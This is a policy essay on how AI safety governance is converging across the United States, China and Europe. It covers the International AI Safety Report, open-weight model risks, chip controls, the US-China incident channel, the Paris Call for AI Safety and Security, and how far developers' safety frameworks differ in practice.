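The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments a common account of the evidence. Mark and Morison note that 96 experts from 30 countries prepared the first edition, published in 2025, and a second followed in 2026. No government has to act on it, so its influence on what developers do is hard to trace.

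Scientific agreement also extends to China, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations suggest. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes from a group led by Zeng Yi in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in Cambridge. For the gravest risks, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down, much as a Western safety framework would. Researchers in the two countries have converged more than their companies have. Staff from Alibaba Cloud contributed to the report, but Alibaba had published no framework of its own when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026.

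### Models that spread without their safeguards

In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can switch between many companies' models. It does not represent the whole market, because most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini go directly to OpenAI or Google. But the figure shows that open-weight models compete seriously for customers who can easily change supplier.

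Models that anyone can download weaken the link between a country's rules and how AI behaves there. If a hospital in Ohio and a criminal in Spain download the same Chinese model, the hospital might add filters and limit what the model can do, while the criminal might remove its refusals. The developer's safety work would then matter much less than what each user did after downloading the model. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, similarly told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model.

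Open-weight models can also make AI more alike across countries, because a weakness in a popular model ends up in every product that companies build on it. Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw a version of this when they wrote that Chinese rules might spread through Chinese companies' exports. DeepSeek's R1 may be an example, since even the downloaded version sometimes repeated the Chinese government's position.

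Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. This is a strong argument against relying on American limits alone, but a weaker one against an international rule on releasing the most dangerous models. Such a rule would need China's agreement.

### Chip controls and the talks between Washington and Beijing

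The American government restricts which AI chips China can buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip available to China under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department also tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting computing power in overseas data centres that month.

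This rivalry makes it harder to share test results. A test of whether a model can hack a power grid measures a danger, but a rival who sees the results also learns how capable the model is. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials defended AI safety talks as a way for Washington to gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because that argument is public, it gives Chinese officials a reason to share less.

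Even so, China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, and held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the official Chinese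 statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called it AI.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech in which Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, the plan most relevant to developers. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions. That agreement is important, but it doesn't cover the tests that companies run.

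Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An incident channel is compatible with that position because neither side has to adopt the other's rules. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators on both sides of a political divide reviewed one another's plants, whereas a channel between governments can pass on only what each government knows about its own developers and chooses to reveal.

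### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories, listed in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), were ten companies and the governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. A day later, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

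*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. xAI and the major Chinese developers are not on either list. American companies split over the Call, but differently from how they split over the EU's Code. Google signed the Code but not the Call, while Meta signed neither.

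Governments' positions have shifted too. Crum notes that at an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025, China and all the EU's member states supported a statement on AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. Twenty-one months later, Britain signed the Paris Call and China did not. The texts differed, so neither country necessarily changed its mind, but one would not have predicted these choices from lasting national habits.

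The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the less sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, which much existing law does not cover well. But they agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing practices, so a company could sign this without changing its testing. Stanciuc also points out that the Call sets no shared risk limits. On open-weight models, developers only acknowledged the risk that someone might remove the safeguards.

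### Whether all three powers have loosened

Mark and Morison argue that the United States, the EU and China are converging on weaker rules. They find that American officials describe the problem as falling behind in innovation, European officials as a lack of public trust, and Chinese officials as threats to stability. Yet they argue that since 2024 all three have increasingly put innovation ahead of precaution.

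Their evidence is limited to prominent policy documents from 2020 to early 2025, which they selected themselves. They were mainly interested in how governments use algorithms for public decisions, such as in the courts, and did not set out to measure the rules on frontier models. Still, the EU's delay of its high-risk duties, which came after their study period, fits their argument well.

Other developments point the opposite way.

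| | Looser since 2024 | Stricter since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI | California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws |
| European Union | Legislators delayed the high-risk duties | The AI Office gained power to enforce the frontier duties |
| China | Officials chose self-assessment for lower-risk agents | Officials reserved filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors |

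The Chinese rules for agents appear in both columns because they are milder than the rules for public chatbots but stricter than before, when China had no specific rules for agents.

Some American developers have also asked for binding limits. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Both companies might benefit from rules that smaller competitors and open-weight developers would struggle to meet. That is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, but it does not make them less strict.

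The loosening argument therefore seems right about many everyday uses of AI but wrong about the law on frontier models, at least in Europe and several American states. However, developers weakened their voluntary pledges to pause while legislators were making safety frameworks compulsory.

### Similar documents and similar conduct

Most of the convergence so far is in documents. The same four measures recur across frontier AI laws, and twelve companies have written safety frameworks in similar vocabulary. But when Stelling and colleagues scored those frameworks against the same criteria, the best scored more than four times as high as the worst. Two developers can both promise to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. One might then run a controlled trial with volunteers, while the other gives the model a multiple-choice test.

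Governments show a similar gap. The World Internet Conference assessed how ready 24 countries were to manage frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and checking compliance, which suggests that governments set up institutions before they can find out what developers are doing. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

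Published versions of the Paris Call differ on verification. The version on the Canadian prime minister's website lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need urgent results. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add verification. Without verification, a shared format for test results would mainly make companies' claims easier to compare.

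Even reliable test results could show developers converging on a lower standard of safety. Suppose attacks succeed against three developers' models 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and two years later the rates are 35%, 40% and 45%. The developers have converged, since the standard deviation has fallen from about 16 percentage points to 4. But the average rate has risen from 30% to 40%, and the safest developer is now worse than the average was before. To distinguish this from real progress, researchers would have to give comparable tests to successive models from the same companies. They would also need to keep some of the questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.
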